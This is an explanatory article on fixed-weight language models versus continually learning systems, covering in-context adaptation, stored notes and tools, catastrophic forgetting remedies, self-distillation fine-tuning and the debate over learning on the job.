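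Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, which determines the answers the model is likely to try. Wu and colleagues altered the pretraining loss so that some models concentrated their probability on fewer tokens. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, these models reasoned better than models with more evenly spread probabilities, although one might expect more varied output to help a model learn from trial and error. The result held for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, but both came from the same team, and the result may not apply to other subjects or training recipes.

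### Why an assistant still produces one token at a time

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but the network still outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program still chooses a token, adds it to the context and repeats. The probabilities mean something different, though. A base model's probability of 0.7 for "tea" is an estimate of how often "tea" comes next in text like its training set. After reinforcement learning, a probability of 0.99 may reflect only that "tea" led to higher rewards.

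*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares two chess programs. One learns from grandmasters' games to predict the move a grandmaster would make. The other has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a "next-move predictor".

The comparison helps separate how a system produces its output from how it was trained, but the second chess program is idealised. A language model can try only a tiny fraction of possible texts during reinforcement learning, and it starts with the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

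## How a fixed model differs from an agent that keeps learning

After developers release a language model, its weights normally stay the same until the next version. It's easy to conclude that such a model can't adapt to anything in use, or that it can only predict and never act. But a network with fixed weights can be part of a system that responds to corrections, keeps notes and edits files. Three questions help to tell these systems apart:

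- Do the system's outputs affect what it receives next?
- What persists from one session to the next?
- Do its weights change?

### One correction in four systems

Suppose a user asks when the town museum closes. The system answers 5 p.m., which was true when developers collected the training text. The user replies that the museum now closes at 6, then asks again the next day in a new session.

| System | Do outputs affect what it receives next? | What persists between sessions? | Do the weights change? | Answer the next day |
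|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model scored on a test set | No | The weights | No | No user, but each new document starts from "5" |
| Chat assistant without stored notes | Yes, through its own text and the user's replies | The weights | No | 5 p.m. |
| Fixed model with tools and stored notes | Yes, also through the results of its actions | The weights, the notes and any changed files | No | 6 p.m., if the program finds the note |
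| System that updates its weights | Yes | The changed weights | Yes | 6 p.m., if the update worked |

A base model being scored on a test set has no user to correct it, but a test document might contain the same conversation between two neighbours. Within that document, the model's probability for "6" would probably rise after the correction. The model's predictions can't change the document, because the scoring program always supplies the real next token.

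When a user corrects a chat assistant about a museum's hours, the correction stays in the context for the rest of the session, so the assistant can answer "6 p.m." a minute later. A new session starts with an empty context and the same weights, so the correction is lost unless a program has saved it as text and puts it back into the context. A system that updates its weights could give the new answer without the correction in its context, although the same update might also change its answers about other museums.

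Acting and learning can occur separately. An agent is a system whose outputs affect what it receives next and which chooses further outputs in response. Continual learning means updating a model's weights from new experience after release while keeping its earlier abilities. A coding assistant with fixed weights can rewrite a whole program without any change to its network. A model trained every night on the day's newspapers would keep changing, but its outputs would have almost no effect on the newspapers. During reinforcement learning, a model acts and its weights change, but the changes normally end before release.

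### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

A language model's probabilities depend on its context as well as its weights, so the same weights can make "5" likely after one context and "6" likely after another. A change in behaviour that comes from the context alone is called in-context adaptation, or in-context learning.

In a transformer, much of this adaptation passes through attention, the calculation that lets one position draw on earlier ones. The network computes a list of values called a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on. The better a key $k_i$ matches the query $q$, the more its value $v_i$ contributes to the output $o$:

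$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}} \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Suppose the context contains two statements about the museum, the assistant's "5" and the user's correction, "6", and the correction's key scores 2 higher against the query than the old answer's key. The correction then supplies 88% of the output and the old answer 12%. Training produced the weights that make a correction match a later question about the same subject, and in use the network applies those weights to new text.

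Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe attention as the solution to a small regression problem, which the network solves afresh at every position. In the simplest version, the problem is to find the output $u$ with the lowest weighted squared distance from the values in the context:

$$\sum_i a_i \lVert u - v_i \rVert^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\sum_i a_i (u - v_i) = 0$. The $a_i$ add up to 1, so $u = \sum_i a_i v_i$, which is the attention output. This kind of regression is non-parametric, meaning it keeps the examples instead of fitting a fixed set of numbers to them. Attention can therefore use a new fact as soon as it appears in the context, and loses it as soon as the program removes it. The derivation covers one calculation in one layer, so it doesn't explain everything a full network can do with an example.

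Context can have a large effect on a model's performance. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights descriptions of software tools and asked it to choose the right call for a user's request. It succeeded 42% of the time, and every time when the context included an expert's answer to the same request. Having an answer to copy made the test easier, but the researchers read 50 of the model's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them, which suggests it was doing more than copying.

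A model may not use a fact even when it is in the context. Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a standard transformer could find items hidden in long texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passkey | 88.6 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| Find a number | 100 | 98.8 | 94.2 |
| Find a long random identifier | 78.0 | 69.2 | 40.8 |
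| Find one item among several similar ones | 79.4 | 83.0 | 61.4 |
| Answer several queries | 58.9 | 48.0 | 29.8 |
| Find several values with the same label | 37.5 | 34.1 | 21.5 |

All six scores are lower at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000, although the required information is always in the context. Leading commercial models handle much longer texts, so these percentages don't apply to them. But the pattern shows why a model's advertised context length is a poor measure of how much text it can use.

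### Notes and tools

A program can carry information between sessions by storing it outside the network. It saves a note such as "The museum closes at 6 p.m.", searches its notes when a related question comes up, and adds the best match to the context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when the Claude assistant seems to remember a user, it is drawing on such a database, separate from the model. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

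The program might not save the correction, it might not find the note later, or the model might give the old answer anyway. If each step works 95% of the time, the user gets the new closing time in about 86% of later sessions. A false note also keeps causing errors until someone deletes it. But a person can read and correct a note far more easily than a fact stored across billions of weights.

Tools extend the loop from text to the world outside the conversation, without requiring a change to the model's weights. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) defines a closed perception–action loop as one in which actions alter the environment that then produces the next input. The definition is for machines with bodies, but a coding agent has a software version of the same loop. The model writes an edit, a program applies it and runs the tests, and the error message becomes part of the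 context for the next edit. If the model deletes a file, later attempts to open it fail.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of May 2026, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as a lower bound. It refers to the person's working time, not the system's running time, and a success rate of one half is too low for most unsupervised work. Still, the result shows that fixed weights don't limit a system to short exchanges.

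### Learning by acting and learning from text

One group of cognitive scientists argues that the way a system acquires its knowledge matters even if the finished system can act. They start from active inference, a theory in which brains constantly reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. A brain can do this by revising its predictions or by acting on the world. Someone who feels colder than expected can accept that the room is cold or put on a coat.

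*Generating meaning* (2024), by Pezzulo, Karl Friston, Andy Clark and others, argues that living things must predict and control the effects of their own actions, which constantly tests their models of the world. A language model learns from text it had no part in producing. The article argues that genuine understanding requires learning through action.

Intervening can answer questions that a passive record leaves open. Suppose storms follow a falling barometer 80% of the time and occur on 20% of days overall. A predictor trained only on past readings and weather can learn the 80% correctly. Someone who turns the needle down by hand finds that storms still come on only 20% of days, so the needle doesn't cause them, which the record alone couldn't show. But text from the internet also includes physics lessons and reports of other people's experiments, so a language model can learn the right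 answer without intervening itself. The disagreement is partly about how much a model can learn from such second-hand accounts.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, call training "passive" when someone other than the learner selects the data. In their account, people first learn about objects by handling them and later attach words to what they have learned, so "fragile" is linked to the experience of breaking things. Developers build many robot systems in the reverse order, adding pictures and movements to a language model.

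Pezzulo and colleagues take some of their evidence from how brains represent space. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, show organised activity before the animal has any experience of navigating. Movement then aligns this activity with the surroundings. They contrast this with fitting a blank network to data that others have collected.

Brains also separate the effects of their own actions from other events. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the motor command to the sensory areas, which can then cancel the predictable sensations. A language model's output, by contrast, joins the context as more tokens. Chat systems partly provide the distinction by marking which text came from the user and which from the assistant, but the marks are also tokens that the model has learned to use.

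These examples show that animals learn differently from language models, but they don't show that a machine has to learn the way animals do. Pezzulo and colleagues accept this. They say it is unclear whether passive training will reach a fundamental limit, and that active and passive learning might produce similar representations of some subjects, including space.

### Is the loop already partly closed?

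In *Predictive Minds* (2023), a reply to *Generating meaning* (published in print in 2024), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue that the passivity of language models is a matter of degree. People carry out plans a model wrote, other software acts on its output, its text appears on web pages, and it influences how readers think. Some of these effects end up in the text used to train later models.

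In their view, the main thing missing is a fast route back from the effects to the weights. They list three ways in which developers might provide one, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. A model's published output enters the training text of the next generation.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. The system updates its weights continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

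A small calculation shows how even the loosest loop can alter what a model learns. Suppose 60% of human-written pages say the museum closes at 5 p.m., and model output makes up 30% of the next training set's statements on the subject. If the model samples from probabilities that match the human pages, 60% of its own statements also say 5 p.m., and the mix stays the same. If it always gives the most probable answer, the share rises to

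$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.72$$

The model's way of choosing tokens has made "5 p.m." easier to predict, even if the museum closes at 6.

Kulveit and colleagues go further and predict that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. Ordinary next-token training only weakly supports this, because it doesn't reward outputs for making later text predictable, and a model selected for a low loss need not try to achieve a low loss. The prediction is more plausible for training that rewards a model for the later consequences of its actions.

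They also expect a tighter loop between a model's actions and their results to give the model more information about itself. A person who could see the world only through security cameras, one of which showed them, could use a description of their own hair to find the right screen, but waving a hand would be quicker. Similarly, a system that acts and then receives the results can find out which events it caused.

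Since 2023, tool use has let language models act and respond to the results within a session. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that an agent that runs code gets feedback on its use of words such as "file" and "delete". This weakens the objection that a language model has only other people's words to rely on. But the feedback is still mostly text in the context, and it changes the weights only if developers train the model further on records of the agent's work. The book also reports no known tests of whether acting changes how a model represents these concepts.

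The contrast with living things is strongest in pretraining, where a language model has no influence on the text it learns from. It is much weaker for an agent working on a task, which can try something, find that it failed and try something else. But most of what the agent finds out is lost after the session unless a program saves it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating the weights would let a system keep new knowledge without using any of its context. It could also improve at skills that are hard to write down as notes. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier abilities.

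The two-weight model from the discussion of gradient descent shows how this happens. It multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Training on inputs of 1 and 1 with a target of 2 gave it weights of (1, 1). If developers then train it on a new example, with inputs of 1 and 0 and a target of 3, only the first weight affects the prediction, so gradient descent raises that weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is 4 instead of 2.

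The weights (3, −1) would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone does not favor that solution. In a language model, the same weights contribute to predictions on a wide range of subjects, so learning something new can interfere with earlier learning in many more ways.

A news article from IBM divides the usual remedies into three groups:

- **Replay** mixes old material with the new. In the two-weight model, training on both examples leads to (3, −1). For a real model, developers need the old data, or a good substitute, and have to pay for training on it again.
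- **Regularisation** limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. The best-known method is DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017.
- **Dynamic architectures** add new weights for new skills. The cost is a network that grows.

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

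$F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ matters for the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally for the old example. If $F_i$ and $\lambda$ are 1 and the new loss is half the squared error, training ends at (2, 1). The model then outputs 3 instead of 2 for the old example and 2 instead of 3 for the new one. The penalty reduces forgetting by limiting how much the model learns from the new example. Training doesn't reach the solution that fits both examples because the penalty pulls each weight separately towards its old value.

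A popular workaround is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones that modify the network's calculations. They can later remove the extra weights to restore the original model. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes can change recipes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

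### Why developers prefer weights they can test once

Even if forgetting were completely solved, developers would still have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM describes the appeal of fixed weights this way: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Developers can test one set of weights before release, give every user the same set, and go back to it when they investigate a fault. If the weights change every day, earlier test results may not hold for the current model.

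A system that keeps learning also needs a rule for whose corrections it learns from. If all users share one set of weights, a false correction from one of them can affect everyone. Transformer warns that malicious users could easily teach such a model to produce racist text, and that even well-meaning users could erode its original training. Giving every user a separate copy avoids this but takes much more storage. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 18 gigabytes, so a million copies would take 18 petabytes. Storing only a small set of added weights for each user, as LoRA allows, would take far less.

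A system with fixed weights can still change if it keeps notes. An assistant with a year of notes can behave quite differently from the one its developers tested, and a note written by an attacker can influence it for months. The practical advantage of fixed weights is that developers can switch the notes off and test the original model again.

### Learning from a model's own adapted answers

Shenfeld and colleagues use in-context adaptation to produce better weight updates. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model in two roles. The student receives only a question $x$. The teacher receives the question along with a demonstration $c$, such as an expert's answer. Training works as follows:

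1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. At each token of that answer, the program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The aim is to reduce the KL divergence between the two:

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\ \big\|\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

(The researchers derived the method from this formula but got the best results with the two distributions the other way round.)

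In the museum example, the student might write "The museum closes at 5 p.m." The teacher, with the new opening hours in its context, gives probabilities similar to the student's for "The museum closes at" and very different ones for the time, so most of the update concerns the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on an expert's sentence, such as "Doors shut at six", would also train the model to copy the expert's wording. This helps explain why the method might disturb less of what the model already does. In one comparison, the teacher's probabilities were 0.68 nats from the original model's, and a conventionally fine-tuned model's were 1.26 nats away.

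To test whether a model could acquire new facts, the researchers collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5 couldn't have read in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the articles. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without asking for them directly.

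| Method | Every detail right | Some correct information and no errors | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Fixed model with the right article in context | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Next-token training on the articles did badly, even though they contained all the facts. Learning to predict the text apparently did little to help the model answer questions about it. Self-distillation did much better, but a fixed model given the right article did slightly better still. The researchers always supplied the right article, whereas a real search would sometimes miss it. This experiment gives little reason to change the model's weights for facts that a search can find reliably.

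Self-distillation looks stronger for skills. With it, one Qwen2.5 model learned three skills in turn (answering science questions, choosing software tools and answering medical questions) and largely kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. In another test, the researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out its reasoning, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses by only 9%.

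These gains took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. They also depend on how well the model adapts in context. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but was 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Some student models picked up phrases like "Based on the text" although they had received no text. Some forgetting remained, and the experiments covered a few planned rounds of training, not months of continuous use.

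Later work disagrees about how well the method protects old abilities. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of reasoning, that a student can learn new tasks by self-distillation and still produce correct solutions to an old one. Ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite those solutions where they conflict with the new task. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which self-distillation increased forgetting, so the method doesn't always protect old abilities in real training.

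### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose changing the network itself. They compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A model's weights store what it learned in training, but nothing it reads in its context is saved to them.

A network design called Hope lets some of the weights change while the network reads. It divides the text into chunks and updates different blocks of weights at different intervals. If one block updates every 500 tokens and another every 4,000, a text of 16,000 tokens produces 32 updates to the fast block and 4 to the slow one. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has stored, while the slow block keeps information for longer. The network can partly recover information that a fast block has lost if a slower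 one still holds it.

Updating a model's weights during a conversation doesn't give it memory between sessions if the program restores the original weights afterward. Developers would have to save the changed weights, which brings back the problems of testing, storage and false corrections.

To test the idea, the researchers adapted two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They then introduced categories of text a few at a time, using three datasets. One contains 150 types of requests to a digital assistant, and another contains 77 types of questions from bank customers. Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, than a system with a separate learning component, and than the same Llama models using only in-context adaptation. The last comparison is the most useful because those models had received the same extra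 training.

At 16,000 tokens, Hope scored lower than the standard transformer on five of six tasks that involved finding items in long texts, including 14.8% against 61.4% for finding one item among several similar ones. On the sixth, it found the passkey every time, compared with 79.8% for the transformer. Hope probably scored lower on the others because attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, while Hope has to compress the text into a fixed-size memory. A version that kept ordinary attention and changed only the other blocks matched or slightly beat the transformer on most tasks. Updating weights therefore seems more useful as an addition to attention than as a replacement for it.

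### Can a longer context replace weight updates?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues against doing without weight updates, but first gives the case for it. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context and adapt to it well, the effect might be the same as learning on the job.

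Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. At 150 words a minute, that makes 9 million words, or around 12 million tokens. Transformer reported in early 2026 that the longest contexts held one to two million tokens. Attention also has to store keys and values for every token. A 61-layer network that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 250 kilobytes per token, or 3 terabytes for the six months. Newer designs store less, and an assistant wouldn't need every word if it kept good notes and loaded only the relevant ones.

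Patel objects that people don't learn by keeping an ever-growing record. He argues that they compress their experience, which helps them generalise. He adds that an enormous amount of useful experience goes to waste. By his estimate, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into running models for users, which reveals how the models fail in real work but doesn't improve them. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that performance can fall when developers serve a model with longer contexts than it had in training. This is a weaker objection than the loss of experience, because training on longer contexts might fix the problem.

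The debate is partly about which kinds of work a model can practice repeatedly. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task, run the tests and start again, but nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company. Patel concludes that a system would have to learn such work from a small amount of real experience. That is a good argument for learning efficiently, but it doesn't prove that the learning has to happen in the weights.

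Transformer describes how much leading researchers disagree about continual learning. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither Amodei nor Douglas claimed that longer contexts would be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI came closer to that view, arguing that larger systems of the present kind will become indistinguishable from human learners.

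The evidence so far favours putting facts that change often in the context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, a fixed model with the right article in its context did at least as well as the model with the best weight update, and a program can replace an article in seconds. The case for weight updates is better for skills that take many examples to learn, but the experiment compared the two approaches only on facts. A useful test would give two copies of a model the same months of real work, with one keeping notes and the other updating its weights. Researchers would then compare them on new tasks and on everything they could do at the start.

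As of early October 2026, the leading general-purpose assistants still didn't appear to update their weights between conversations. Developers do train later versions on records of earlier use, which is one of the routes Kulveit and colleagues described. But the user who corrected the museum's closing time still needs a saved note, a successful search or the next release for the assistant to get it right in a later conversation.
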